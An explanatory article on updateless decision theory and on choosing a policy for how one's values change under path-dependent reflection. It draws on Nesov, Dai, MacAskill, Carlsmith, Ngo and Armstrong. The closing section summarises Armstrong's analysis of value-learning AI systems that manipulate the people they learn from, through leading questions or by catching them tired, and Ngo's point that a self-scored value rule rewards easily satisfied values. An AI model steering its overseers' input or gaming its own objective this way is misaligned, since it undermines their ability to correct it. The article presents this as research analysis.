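# Choosing a policy for forming values before reflection begins: the updateless approach

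## What do "updateless" choice and "reflection on values" mean?

The updateless approach to forming values is a proposal in decision theory for agents that expect their values to change as they think. People and institutions that examine what they care about often end up with different values, and which values they end up with may depend on which arguments and experiences reached them first. Before this reflection begins, an agent that takes the updateless approach considers the courses its thinking could take and chooses a single policy that covers all of them. It then follows that policy whichever course its thinking takes.

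Few people have written directly about the proposal, and they have done so mostly in forum posts and comments from 2023 to 2026. These draw on two older lines of work. One is a branch of decision theory that developed from 2009 on LessWrong, an online forum that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky started that year. The other is philosophical writing on what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer.

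### The counterfactual mugging

A prior is the set of probabilities an agent assigns before it takes its observations into account. For a fair coin still in the air, the prior gives heads and tails probability one half each. An agent usually takes an observation into account by conditioning, which means dropping every possibility the observation rules out and scaling up the probabilities of the rest until they sum to one. The probability of a hypothesis H after evidence E is P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E). After seeing the coin land tails, the agent gives tails probability one.

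A policy is a rule that specifies what the agent will do in every situation it might face. "Take an umbrella if the forecast is rain, otherwise leave it at home" is a policy, while taking an umbrella is an act. With two possible forecasts and two possible acts, there are four policies, two of which lead to the same act whatever the forecast.

An agent can choose an act after conditioning on what it has observed, or choose a policy before conditioning. Both usually lead to the same behaviour, but *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes a case where they don't. Omega, an imaginary being that never lies and can work out what a person would do in situations that never arise, tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the person for $100. On heads, it pays the person $10,000, but only if that person would have handed over the $100 on tails. The coin has landed tails, so Omega asks for the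 $100.

| Policy | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails | Value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The last column gives expected utility, which is found by multiplying each outcome's value (here, in dollars) by its probability and adding the results. Before the toss, the policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. Once the person knows that the coin came up tails, the probability of heads is zero, so paying has an expected utility of −$100. The person still wants the same things and has only learned how the coin landed.

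Nesov's setup rules out the easier reasons to pay. Omega will never return, so paying can't improve your reputation with it (a repeated mugging is a different and easier problem). Someone who had known of the game in advance could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 for refusing, but nobody hears of the game until the coin has landed. Nesov also supposes that the coin lands tails in practically every branch of a many-worlds physics, so that no parallel self is collecting the prize.

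The LessWrong entry on updateless decision theory treats the case as an example of dynamic inconsistency, meaning that an agent able to commit early would strictly prefer a different choice from the one it makes when the moment arrives. This happens under both leading theories of rational choice. In evidential decision theory, an agent picks the act that would be the best news about the world, while in causal decision theory it counts only what the act brings about. Agents of either kind refuse to pay Omega after the toss, though they would have agreed to pay if asked early enough. For a causal agent, that means before Omega examines the person, because a later promise can no longer cause the prediction.

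The same structure can arise without a superhuman predictor. In an example from the LessWrong entry, Alice warns Bob that she will hunt him down and beat him up if he steals from her, and Bob steals something small. Carrying out the threat now would take effort and gain Alice nothing. But Bob would not have stolen from someone he believed was the sort of person who follows through, and if such people rarely suffer thefts, they rarely have to carry out their threats.

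### The updateless rule

In August 2009 Wei Dai, a contributor to the same forum, proposed a way of choosing under which the agent pays Omega. Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) describes the updateless idea but does not yet use the word "updateless", as the *Timeline of decision theory* notes. Dai pictures the decision-maker as a program whose input holds all its memories and sensory data, and asks which output it should return. The program compares how each possible output on that input would affect everything it has preferences about. In the mugging, the same output determines both what the agent does when Omega asks for the money and what Omega predicts it would do. When both are weighted by the prior, the prize is worth more than the payment, so the agent pays.

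The rule in its general form is short. Out of all the possible maps from observations to actions, the agent picks the one with the highest expected utility under its prior, and then does whatever that map gives for the observation it actually makes. Write w for a possible world, P(w) for its prior probability, and U(w, π) for how good things are in w if the agent follows policy π. The value of a policy is then

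V(π) = Σ P(w) × U(w, π), summed over all worlds w,

and the agent follows the π with the highest V. An agent that conditions first would put P(w | observation) in place of P(w), and would compare single acts where the updateless agent compares whole policies.

Dai's first version of updateless decision theory (UDT) used the prior, but chose an act for each observation separately instead of choosing the whole map from observations to acts at once. The LessWrong entry gives an example of how this can go wrong. Experimenters flip a coin, show it to the agent, and offer a choice between $10 and $20. They also simulate what the agent would have chosen had the coin landed the other way, and pay nothing if the two answers differ. The best policy is to take $20 however the coin lands. But suppose the agent treats its two answers as independent and gives probability p to its other self taking the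 $20. Then taking $20 is worth 20p and taking $10 is worth 10(1 − p), so the agent takes $10 whenever p is below one third. Dai's correction, called UDT 1.1, is to choose the entire map at once. The four possible maps pay $20, $10, $0 and $0, so an agent using UDT 1.1 takes the $20. The difference matters for an agent planning across many possible courses of thought, because an act on one course may be worth doing only in combination with its acts on the others.

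Despite the name, an updateless agent does respond to evidence, in the way its policy prescribes. Dai illustrates this with an urn of five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent must state the probability that the next ball will be red, and a logarithmic score rewards accuracy. The policy with the best average score under the prior is to state the share of red among the balls still in the urn. An agent following this policy states the same probabilities that conditioning gives: 0.5 at first, 0.444 after one red ball, 0.375 after two, and 0.429 if the third ball is white.

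This agreement holds whenever the agent's response to an observation affects only the worlds in which it makes that observation. We can then group the possible worlds by what the agent would observe in them and write V(π) as a sum of separate terms, one for each observation. The agent maximises the sum by maximising each term, which is the same as conditioning on that observation and picking the best act. The mugging doesn't meet this condition, because what the agent does on tails helps to determine what it gets on heads.

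This also answers an objection that the philosopher William MacAskill raises in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). He imagines someone whose prior is that they prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but who then tastes both and finds the reverse. He suggests that an agent guided by its prior would have to eat the avocado. But suppose the prior gave avocado a 70% chance of being the favourite. Under that prior, a policy of always choosing avocado has a 70% chance of giving the agent its favourite, while a policy of tasting both and choosing the one it prefers is certain to do so. The second policy is therefore better by the prior itself, and it leads the agent to choose hummus.

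### Judging acts or judging policies

MacAskill has a stronger complaint, which many academic philosophers share. He objects to functional decision theory, a close relative of Dai's proposal. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) sets out the theory, and *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020), published in the *Journal of Philosophy*, defends it. An agent following this theory asks which output of its decision function would lead to the best outcome, rather than which physical act would. Dai's proposal differs in its details, but the complaint also applies to it, because the complaint concerns what an agent should do when it already knows what situation it is in.

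MacAskill holds that any plausible theory must respect a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: an agent that is certain which state of the world it is in, and what each act would yield, should take the act that yields most. Paying Omega after tails violates this principle, and a case he calls Bomb involves a far more painful violation. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a live bomb that will burn the agent to death, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, put the bomb there because she predicted that the agent would go right. She would have left the box empty if she had predicted that the agent would go left. Judged by the prior, a policy of going left saves $100 nearly always and kills the agent once in 10²⁴ cases, so it is the better policy unless the agent rates its own death as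 worse than losing something like 10²⁶ dollars. But an agent that follows this policy will take the left box even in the rare case where the predictor has erred and it can see the bomb inside.

Abram Demski, a decision theorist who defends updatelessness, replied in the discussion under MacAskill's note that the choice is optimal under the probabilities that define the problem. Bomb's description includes the predictor's error rate, and therefore all the cases where things go well, so an assessor may insist on counting them. MacAskill would rather assess acts and dispositions separately. One can say that it is best to be the kind of person who would pay Omega, and still say that paying is a mistake. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a critique from June 2026, makes the same distinction. It argues that decision theories concern which decisions are sensible, not which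 dispositions to have or how to program an AI.

Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed the Yudkowsky and Soares paper for a journal, uses blackmail to make the point. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), he imagines that paying a blackmailer $1, once, would save you from ruin. It may be true that people who never pay seldom attract blackmailers, but you have already attracted one. "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He also questions the claim that agents who judge by policy do better. Among people who have already been threatened, those who pay do better. Those who refuse may do better if the comparison covers whole lives, including how often threats arrive, but even that depends on their surroundings, since someone might make a point of punishing agents who refuse.

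The case for judging policies looks better in a symmetrical version of the mugging. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $10,000 to anyone who would also have paid had it landed the other way. People who would pay either way leave with $9,900 for certain, so none of them ends up in an unlucky branch. People who would refuse either way leave with nothing. Someone who judges single acts can still say that each payment, taken alone, wasted $100. Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its verdict on his own example from neutral premises, and that seems true of the whole dispute.

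The disagreement is narrower than it looks, though, because neither critic denies that an agent can sensibly ask in advance what sort of agent to become. Schwarz describes this as the question an engineer faces when building something that will have to make choices over a lifetime. Both deny that the answer makes it rational to comply later, when complying makes the agent worse off. Someone about to start reflecting on their values is in the engineer's position, so on either view they can sensibly ask which policy to choose. It is much less clear whether they will have reason to keep to it afterwards.

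### Reflection on values

The person facing Omega wants money just as much after the toss as before. Reflection, by contrast, is any process of thought, argument and experience through which an agent revises its values.

Reflection on values differs from learning facts because it can change a person's aims. In an example from the LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He picks box A, but the diamond is in box B. His decision was box A, but his "volition", what he actually wanted, was box B, so a friend who knows where the diamond is would not help him by handing him box A. Better information would change Fred's choice but not his aim. After a year of reading and argument, however, Fred may find that he no longer cares about diamonds, or that he cares much more about the people who mine them. He can find out where the diamond is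 by opening a box, but he cannot find out that way whether he has discovered what he valued all along or has merely come to value something else.

Two well-known proposals would make the future depend heavily on reflection. Yudkowsky (2004) offered one in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, as an account of what an advanced AI should aim at. He thought it a mistake to program in the desires that people now believe they have. As LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* summarises the proposal, the AI would instead predict what an idealised humanity would want if its members "knew more, thought faster", had come closer to being the people they hoped to be, and had spent longer growing up together. It would repeat the prediction for humanity as a whole and look for the desires on which the results agree. The fuller wording in the encyclopedia entry *Coherent extrapolated volition* restricts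 the idea to cases where the extrapolation "converges rather than diverges", so Yudkowsky's scheme allows for the possibility that idealised people would still want different things.

The long reflection is a proposal for people to do the thinking themselves. The philosopher Toby Ord describes it in *The Precipice* (2020), and MacAskill has also argued for it. Humanity would first reduce the risk of extinction and other permanent disasters to a very low level. It would then put off irreversible steps, for centuries if necessary, while it worked out what kind of future would be best.

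Either way, somebody has to set up the process. The designers of an extrapolating AI must decide what "knew more" covers and in what order the imagined people learn it. The organizers of a long reflection must decide who takes part, which arguments they hear early, and when they may stop. All of them will make these decisions using the values they hold before any of the reflection has happened.

An updateless agent chooses from that position, and its rule can apply to more than coins and payments. The observation could be an argument the agent has heard or a life it has lived through, and the response could be a change in what it cares about. But V(π) can rank policies only once someone has supplied the utility function U, which is itself a statement of values. In the mugging, the source of U doesn't matter because the person wants money throughout. This leaves open whether a policy can also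 determine the values themselves.

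## Why might an agent not want to be bound by the path its reflection happens to take?

Reflection is path dependent when the values someone ends up with depend on the order or accidents of their thinking, and not only on where they started. This can happen even to a careful reader who gets no facts wrong, as an invented case shows.

Ines manages a bequest of $100,000. The donor asked her to spend all of it on the organ in his village church, though his will leaves the decision to her. She could buy mosquito nets instead, which would save lives. She has two essays to read before she decides.

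The welfare essay argues that only how someone's life goes matters, and that the dead have no lives left to go well or badly. On this view, her sense of obligation to the donor comes from a habit that is useful among the living but mistaken here. In the promise essay's main example, she imagines that she once made a secret promise to a dying friend, and she finds that she would still feel bound to keep it. The essay treats her wish to do more good elsewhere as the kind of temptation that promises exist to resist. Each essay relies on a feeling she would distrust after reading the other, so each persuades her only if she reads it first.

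If she reads the welfare essay first, she ends up caring only about welfare, but if she reads the promise essay first, she ends up thinking the donor's wish is binding. Either way, the essay she reads second no longer moves her. Since she reads both, the difference in her final values comes only from which essay was on top of the pile.

An agent that conditions on evidence ends up with the same beliefs whatever order the evidence comes in. Conditioning on A and then on B gives P(H | A and B), and so does conditioning on B and then on A. The order of Ines's essays matters because the first changes the standards by which she judges the second. Two essays can come in only two orders, but ten can come in 3,628,800, though many of those may lead to the same values.

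Before she reads anything, Ines gives some weight to both considerations. A $20,000 repair would honour most of what the donor wanted, and the other $80,000 would still buy many nets. Suppose she currently values spending everything on nets at 60 points, spending everything on the organ at 50, and splitting the money at 80. Suppose also that either essay is equally likely to be on top.

| Policy | Welfare essay first | Promise essay first | Average on her present view |
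|---|---|---|---|
| Act on whatever she ends up believing | All on nets: 60 | All on the organ: 50 | 55 |
| Split the money either way | 80 | 80 | 80 |

Whichever order Ines reads the papers in, she won't choose to split the money afterwards. One order would lead her to think the organ worthless, and the other would lead her to think she has no right to scale back the donor's wish. So if she reads before deciding, the order of the papers determines where the money goes, and either result is one she now considers worse than a split.

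### Would better reflection remove the problem?

The order in which Ines reads might stop mattering if she knew more and thought for longer. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines this possibility in an essay on the limits of idealised values. He discusses the view that something is valuable for a person because that person would value it after some ideal process of reflection. He finds the view attractive, partly because it explains how people can be wrong about what they value. For example, someone who dotes on a puppy without realising that it is a simple robot would stop if he knew.

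Carlsmith introduces his doubts by comparing people with a robot whose code has a slot where the programmers have written "maximise paperclips". The programmers can make the robot cleverer without changing the slot, and be sure that it still wants the same thing. People have no such slot, only a tangle of often contradictory wants, habits and intuitions, which the ideal process has to turn into definite values. On this view, a person's values are whatever the process produces, so people can't test the process by checking whether it left their values unchanged. They also can't test it against an independent moral truth, because the view denies that there is one.

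Full information may not single out one process. Ines reads both essays whichever comes first, and Carlsmith thinks that order could also matter for people who eventually learned every relevant fact. More generally, he argues that if knowing about the world can't tell people what to want for its own sake, knowing more about it can't either. A fully informed person would still have to decide how far to trust a simple principle that conflicts with a stubborn intuition. Carlsmith imagines meeting a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world is full of tiny mirrors bouncing light around in patterns that it can't explain to him. He would rather have a world of happy puppies, and he can't tell whether this other self has seen something precious or has simply become alien.

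People could instead choose how to reflect. But they may be torn about that too, and Carlsmith suggests that their choice might vary with the weather, their breakfast, or the order in which they had read certain books. Some people would happily choose a process that left them permanently ignorant. It seems possible to make a mistake about how to reflect, but under this approach no choice could be a mistake.

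It doesn't help to ask which process an agent would choose after reflecting properly. Carlsmith compares this to telling a group that can't agree on a voting method to vote on it using the best method. A process may well lead people to approve of it, but that is too easy a test, since someone brainwashed into loving paperclips may well approve of the brainwashing.

Carlsmith can still treat some pursuits, such as eating bricks or torturing cats, as mistakes, because he expects that hardly any of his possible idealised selves would want to do these things, even if those selves disagree about much else. He also allows that different processes might converge, but he claims that they might not, and that nothing would then make one of them the right one.

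### A map of the whole tree

The updateless reply to this problem came up in a discussion of AI. Carlsmith (2024), in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, asked what it would take to get the main benefits of superintelligent AI while avoiding a bad AI takeover. One commenter objected to a passage that applies his view of idealised values, which is that there are only facts about what you would value after countless hypothetical processes, and you must choose now "which of those hypotheticals to give authority to". The commenter said this was already a theory of metaethics, the study of what (if anything) makes moral claims true, and did not want humanity to stake everything on one such theory. Another commenter granted that there is no canonical way to pick out human values, but argued that anyone who uses an AI to make long-term plans chooses some way of interpreting people, and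 that trying to avoid the choice only leaves it unexamined.

A third commenter, called the critic below, doubted the whole idea of values on reflection. The critic thought that moral development is "almost certainly so path-dependent" that coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's scheme for predicting what an idealised humanity would want, probably makes no sense. This claim is stronger than Carlsmith's, and the critic supports it with general remarks about how brains change rather than with studies of people reflecting.

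In reply, the commenter accepted the path dependence and described the possible courses of reflection as a tree that forks wherever a different argument or experience might come next. The commenter took the lesson of updatelessness to be that it is saner to look at the whole tree than at any one leaf, and that decisions at every leaf should, where feasible, follow a map of the tree. Path dependence is then, in the commenter's words, "not necessarily a problem in principle, only in practice".

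Ines's tree has one fork and two leaves. If she reads the welfare essay first and then consults a map of the tree, she learns that she could have been equally well informed and reached the opposite conclusion. The map may not change her mind, but it gives her a reason to be less confident that the welfare essay persuaded her on its merits.

When the critic objected that people can't be updateless, the commenter offered a more modest version. Someone who isn't updateless can still consult an external map that gives advice on their present situation and shows how following it would affect the other possibilities. The commenter compared this to two calculators of different makes, one on Earth and one on Mars. Both give the same answer to the same sum, so they coordinate what happens on the two planets without any signal passing between them. In the same way, one computation can turn up on many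 branches of someone's reflection and coordinate what the person does on all of them. This computation can be much smaller and easier to understand than the whole person.

Before opening either essay, Ines could write "$20,000 for the organ, the rest for nets" on an index card. Both later versions of her, one on each branch, would then have the same instruction, even though they can never confer. They wouldn't have to agree about anything else. The commenter stressed that such a map need not impose one pattern on every branch, since branches that share some problems can learn from each other and still develop differently.

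Ines could write the card easily because she already had a view about the bequest. The source of the map's advice is less clear when the people on different branches disagree about what matters and nobody has settled the question beforehand. Another forum comment, about the long reflection, suggests having the people on each possible course of reflection say which courses they consider legitimate. The result would be a fixed point, a set of weights that reproduces itself when everyone votes with those weights. A course on which a hostile AI seized power, for instance, would not be legitimate.

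Carlsmith's point about processes that approve of themselves applies to this proposal. Suppose the two versions of Ines each vote for their own branch, with voting power equal to their weight. The result will match the starting weights, whether those are 50 and 50, 90 and 10, or any other division, so somebody has to choose the weights at the start. Banning votes for one's own branch would remove a single rogue branch that no other branch supports, but two rogue branches could still vote for each other.

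### Which influences belong on the map

Friends, teachers, advertisers and swindlers all change what people value, so a map of every branch will include those on which a swindler succeeded. The commenter suggested using the idea of a boundary, or membrane, from discussions of respect for autonomy. Other people would still be a source of new possibilities, but the map would cover only reflections shaped by appropriate outside influences. A person on any branch could in principle look at the map, though a boundary might have to control that access too, partly because reading the map is itself an influence. For example, Ines might adopt an opinion merely because she saw that most of her other selves held it.

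The agent then has to decide which influences are appropriate, and Carlsmith's examples show how hard that is. Suppose an altruist learns that a certain novel, which contains no falsehoods or logical errors, regularly turns its readers into egoists and would do the same to her. She might call this brainwashing before reading the novel, but afterwards she would call it insight. Carlsmith considers treating an influence as suspect if it would have worked whatever its content, as with an orator who can convince an audience of anything. But this test would also make people's attachment to the town they were raised in suspect, since they would have grown attached to whichever town it was, and hardly anyone regards that as manipulation. The novel would pass the test, because it changes readers through what it says.

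Somebody therefore has to decide what counts as swindling before a boundary can keep swindlers out. Some cases are easy, such as threats and drugs slipped into a drink, and a boundary that excluded only those would still be worth having. In the hard cases, whoever draws the boundary will rely on the values they hold before reflection begins.

### Could a person use such a map?

The critic thought that the practical problems "basically doom the entire enterprise" for people. One is that people have limited minds and no access to their own source code, and the critic knew of no way for them to be even weakly updateless.

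The external map is a partial answer to this. Ines can write on a card without understanding how her brain works, but she needs to know roughly where each branch leads, and she can sometimes find that out from other people. Carlsmith's altruist knows what the novel would do to her without having opened it, and Ines could ask earlier readers of the essays what they came to believe and which essay they read first. But nobody can collect such reports about an argument that no one has thought of yet. Another forum commenter, who shared the critic's doubts, pointed out that early updateless theories assumed agents with unlimited logical and computing power. Such an agent would already have worked through every argument and would have very little reflection left to do, so those theories fit badly with the situation where someone would want a policy for reflecting.

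The commenter answered that a map can be useful without being as precise as the territory. That seems right for the territory's broad features. Nobody will trace all 3,628,800 orders in which ten essays can be read, but Ines may notice that an essay which explains away a rival feeling tends to persuade her if she reads it first. She could then decide to wait a month before acting on any essay of that sort, and this rule would cover a huge number of branches. But if the rule is bad, she will repeat the mistake on all of them.

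The critic also objects that brains never stop changing. Reward and punishment release chemicals that rearrange the brain, which the critic likened to "micro-scale brain surgery" that continues until death. Even a digital copy of a brain would have to keep changing in this way to remain human in any sense that matters for its decisions. So there may be no fixed computation whose answer is a person's true morality.

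The map doesn't require one, because it can treat changes in the brain as more forks in the tree, and a card in a drawer stays the same while its owner changes. But Ines still has to read the card, work out what it means, and want to follow it, all with the changed brain. The comparison with calculators fails here. Two calculators agree because both do arithmetic correctly, but if the card had said only "honour the heart of the donor's request", the two later versions of Ines could both follow it sincerely and spend quite different sums on the organ.

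The critic also doubted that beliefs and values are separate in a human mind. The updateless rule uses both, since it multiplies the probability of each world by how good things are in it. A mild form of the doubt doesn't undermine the rule. If we double the probability of one possible world, halve the value of everything that could happen there, and rescale the probabilities to sum to one, every policy keeps its place in the ranking. Ines can therefore choose a policy without knowing which part of her attitude is belief and which is value.

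The doubt is more serious if it means that people have no steady ranking of policies at all. The critic accepted that talk of preferences makes sense in ordinary conversation, as when someone wants to keep enough money in the bank, but thought it stops making sense when applied to whole futures that people couldn't even tell apart. If that is correct, Ines can choose a rule for one bequest but not for everything she might ever come to care about. A better map would not help her, because she would still lack steady preferences for comparing the branches. Even if the critic is right, people can still choose policies for forks they can foresee and decisions they can describe. That is a much more modest practice than the commenter's first proposal, which had people follow the map at every leaf.

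### Why trust the starting standpoint?

The scores in the table for Ines's bequest are based on what she valued before she read anything. But those values are as much an accident as the order of the essays. If she had grown up in the donor's village, she might have given 90 points to spending everything on the organ. Using an even earlier view wouldn't solve this, because earlier accidents shaped that view too, and as a young child she had no opinion about bequests.

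Ines's earlier view has the advantage of being undecided between these two branches, whereas each later Ines has learned to explain away the other's reasons. But her earlier self is undecided because she hasn't read the essays. If the welfare essay contains a real discovery, the Ines who accepts it knows something she didn't know before.

Here, though, Ines has good reason to discount what either later self would say. She knows in advance that whichever essay she reads first will convince her, whether or not it is right, so being convinced gives her no evidence that it is right. If the welfare essay convinced her in both orders, a sensible policy would let her follow it, because her being convinced would no longer depend on which essay she happened to read first.

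This reasoning assumes that the essays can be right or wrong about what is valuable. Carlsmith notes that people ordinarily distrust an orator who can argue for anything, because being persuaded by him is a poor guide to the truth. If there is no independent truth about what is valuable, that reason disappears, and the remaining reason is that Ines, as she is now, does not want the order of a pile of essays to decide her values. *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* defends deferring to one's idealised values whether or not there is an objective morality. If there is, those values can hopefully track it, and if there isn't, they still point to something "meaningful and personally relevant". Path dependence weakens the second half of this defence, because Ines may have several sets of idealised values and no way of telling which is hers.

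How much path dependence should trouble someone depends on how settled their values already are. In a reply to Carlsmith's essay on idealised values, one reader argued that people who are very unsure of their values have almost everything to gain from open-ended reflection, while people with firm convictions also risk losing something they think worth fighting for. By the same reasoning, people with firm convictions have more reason to restrict in advance where reflection may take them. Path dependence might also matter less in practice than in theory, since an agent has less reason to care which path it takes if most of them lead somewhere good. One commenter in the AI discussion agreed that human values depend on the path, but expected an unimaginably good future from a superintelligence that did anything people roughly want.

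Carlsmith responds that people must partly create their values. He borrows a contrast between passive and active ethics from the philosopher Ruth Chang, in which a passive agent looks for a standard and tries to conform to it. Carlsmith thinks that people who defer to their idealised selves can be as passive as believers in objective moral facts, and that this can trap them in a circle. For example, someone might hold that she should do whatever she would do with full information. Once she has full information, "whatever I would do now" doesn't tell her what to do, so at some point she has to choose without copying anyone. He expects such choices to arise all along the way, not only once the facts are in. A friend of his worried that his own idealised self might be like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith thinks the friend could simply reject that self, because what he would become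 under certain conditions is one more fact for him to respond to. Carlsmith admits that he has no worked-out account of how such a choice differs from an arbitrary one.

On this view, possible selves are advisers. Carlsmith imagines a civilisation of ghostly copies of himself exploring everything that anyone could know or think. He would be inclined to defer to them at first, but less so as they became stranger. The external map, in its modest version, is also a source of advice, and an agent can reject advice she disagrees with. After starting with the promise essay, Ines can read her card, understand why she wrote it, and still give the whole $100,000 to the organ. If she would do that on one branch and buy only nets on the other, the average drops back to 55. To get the 80 points, she has to follow the card on both branches, when she no longer agrees with it on either. Carlsmith's view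 allows her to write the card as a way of deciding what to value, but doesn't oblige her to keep to it later.

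## What exactly would the agent be choosing?

Ines wrote on her index card how to spend the bequest, but not what to care about. She could have been more ambitious and written "give both essays equal weight, whichever comes first". If she managed to follow that instruction, she would not have to act against her later values, because they would favour splitting the money. The instruction is a value-forming rule, which takes an agent's history and returns the values the agent should then have. An agent that chose such a rule in advance would be choosing its future values as well as its future acts.

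In a short forum post, the AI researcher Richard Ngo tried to work out how this could fit into updateless decision theory. He revised his answer as he wrote and said he hadn't thought much about the matter. His discarded versions are still useful because each one lacks something the agent needs.

### Old beliefs with new values

Ngo began with a sketch known as UDT2, which is meant for agents with limited time to think. An agent that now believes Y and has the utility function U goes back to an earlier state of belief, X. From there it spends a little time looking for the policy P that would do best by U, given what it expected at X. It then does whatever P prescribes for its present situation, which Ngo writes as P(Y). (P here stands for a policy, and Pr will stand for a probability.)

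This agent sets aside its recent information but keeps its recent values, a combination that made Ngo suspicious. An agent that sets aside so much information that it no longer knows who or where it is would hardly know what it cares about.

The scheme also does nothing about path dependence. Suppose Ines has read the welfare essay first and now cares only about welfare. She imagines herself back in the morning, when she didn't know which essay was on top, but she judges the policies by her new values. She therefore chooses to spend everything on nets, whichever essay is on top. If she had read the promise essay first, the same procedure would have led her to spend everything on the organ, whichever essay was on top. Each Ines can carry out her policy only on her own branch, so the order of the pile still decides where the money goes.

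One reply to Ngo was that he had misread the older theory. Its developers assumed that an agent has one unchanging set of preferences, separate from its knowledge. On that assumption, an agent that goes back to its earlier beliefs also goes back to the preferences it had then, and any change in its utility function since then is a bug. Ines would go back to the values she had that morning too, and would split the money. Ngo agreed that until recently people had nearly always pictured the theory this way. But he thought it misleading to imagine an agent that has its prior and utility function from the very beginning, and he was looking for another picture.

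### A policy for whatever the agent comes to want

Ngo's next idea was to give the earlier agent no utility function. It would choose a policy P(Y, U), which takes the agent's later beliefs and values as inputs. One such policy is "Do whatever you then want most". Ngo recalled that Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, had once briefly suggested something similar, going back to being "mostly ignorant about the content of my values". An agent in that position would treat its own values as uncertain, just as it treats the result of a coin toss before the coin lands.

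The earlier agent would look for the policy that does best, on average, by all the utility functions it might come to have. Such an average needs a common scale, which utility functions don't have. If we multiply all of someone's utilities by ten, the new numbers describe the same choices. We could therefore score the welfare-minded Ines out of 100 or out of 1,000, but the second scale would give her ten times as much weight in the average against the Ines who believes in promises. Ngo concluded that there is no canonical way to add up the utilities of different agents.

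Often the scale makes no difference. If each later self can affect only its own branch, and cares only about that branch, then "do whatever you then want most" gives every self the best result it can get, so no way of weighting the selves would favour another policy. The scale matters when one self can give something up to benefit another.

Ngo illustrated such an exchange with two imaginary worlds. In lollipop world, lollipops are easy to make and paperclips are hard, while in paperclip world it is the other way round. Suppose you love only paperclips and find yourself in lollipop world. A lollipop-lover tells you that, before she knew which world she was in, she committed to giving all her resources to paperclip-lovers in paperclip world, as long as they gave her all of theirs in lollipop world. She now asks for your resources.

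Ngo thought that an updateless agent should hand them over. Suppose the two worlds were equally likely beforehand, and each of you can make 10 of the easy good or 1 of the hard one. Without the deal, you could expect (10 + 1) / 2 = 5.5 paperclips. With it, you get 20 in paperclip world and none in lollipop world, an average of 10. The lollipop-lover gains just as much in lollipops.

One agent's possible selves can make a similar exchange. Suppose an agent can make 10 of the easy good or 1 of the hard one, and that in either world reflection is equally likely to lead it to love lollipops or paperclips. That gives four equally likely cases.

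| World, and what the agent comes to love | Policy: make what you love | Policy: make what is easy |
|---|---|---|
| Lollipop world, loves lollipops | 10 lollipops | 10 lollipops |
| Lollipop world, loves paperclips | 1 paperclip | 10 lollipops |
| Paperclip world, loves lollipops | 1 lollipop | 10 paperclips |
| Paperclip world, loves paperclips | 10 paperclips | 10 paperclips |
| Average over the four cases | 2.75 of each | 5 of each |

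If, before it reflects, the agent wants both lollipops and paperclips to exist, it should choose to make whichever is easier. It doesn't need a view on how many lollipops a paperclip is worth, because it can expect more of both.

But the self that comes to love lollipops in paperclip world gets no lollipops, when it could have had one. The extra lollipops are all made when the agent has come to love paperclips. They make up for the loss only if the lollipop-lover's values are nosy, meaning that they extend to worlds where the agent came to value something else. If each self instead counts only the good it loves, and only in its own case, making what you love scores 10, 1, 1 and 10, an average of 5.5, while making what is easy scores 10, 0, 0 and 10, an average of 5. This reverses the ranking of the two policies, although the agent makes the same things as before.

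With other yields, the agent has to decide how many lollipops a paperclip is worth. Suppose it can make 4 paperclips or 1 lollipop in paperclip world, and 10 lollipops or 6 paperclips in lollipop world. If it makes what it loves, it can expect 2.75 lollipops and 2.5 paperclips. If it makes whichever good it can make more of, it can expect 5 lollipops and 2 paperclips. The second policy yields 2.25 more lollipops but half a paperclip less, so it is better only if a paperclip is worth less than 4.5 lollipops.

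Neither later self can supply that exchange rate, since each cares about only one of the goods, so the earlier agent has to supply it. But once it has a rate, it may have no use for what the later selves think. If it considers a paperclip worth two lollipops, for example, its best policy is to make paperclips in both worlds, whatever it comes to love.

### A rule that marks its own work

Ngo then suggested that the earlier agent should choose a value-forming rule along with the policy. He called the rule V (here it has nothing to do with V(π), the expected utility of a policy). Given a later state of belief Y, the rule returns a utility function V(Y), and it puts all the utility functions it returns on one scale. The agent picks the policy and the rule together, so that what it does in each state scores as well as possible by the values it has in that state:

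score(P, V) = Σ Pr(Y | X) × V(Y)[result of doing P(Y)], summed over all later states Y.

Ngo withdrew this version in an edit, saying only that it doesn't work. The fault is that the agent judges each rule only by the values that rule returns, so it does best by choosing a rule that returns easily satisfied values. In the original lollipop example, an agent that lets reflection run its course can score at most 5.5. It scores 10 with the rule "love whatever is easy to make", and 1,000 with a rule that rates every possible outcome at 1,000, even if it makes nothing. Capping the scores doesn't help, because if no outcome can be worth more than 1, a rule that rates every outcome at 1 gets a perfect score.

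Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, analyses a milder form of this temptation in AI systems that learn their values from people while operating. Such a system already has some values when it is learning others, so it has a motive to influence what it learns. It might ask leading questions, for instance, or wait until the people it asks are tired.

His main example is an agent that can either bake one cake or kill three people. It thinks it equally likely that cakes are good and that deaths are good, with each cake or death worth 1 if it is the good thing. Before acting, it can ask its programmers, and their answer will settle the matter. Armstrong has the agent score each possible world w by every candidate utility function u, weighted by the probability in that world that u is correct:

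value of act a = Σ Pr(w | e, a) × [Σ u(w) × Pr(u is correct | w)],

where e is the evidence so far, the outer sum runs over worlds, and the inner one runs over utility functions. "Correct" means only that the agent's design treats u as the right one, and Armstrong takes no position on whether there is a true morality.

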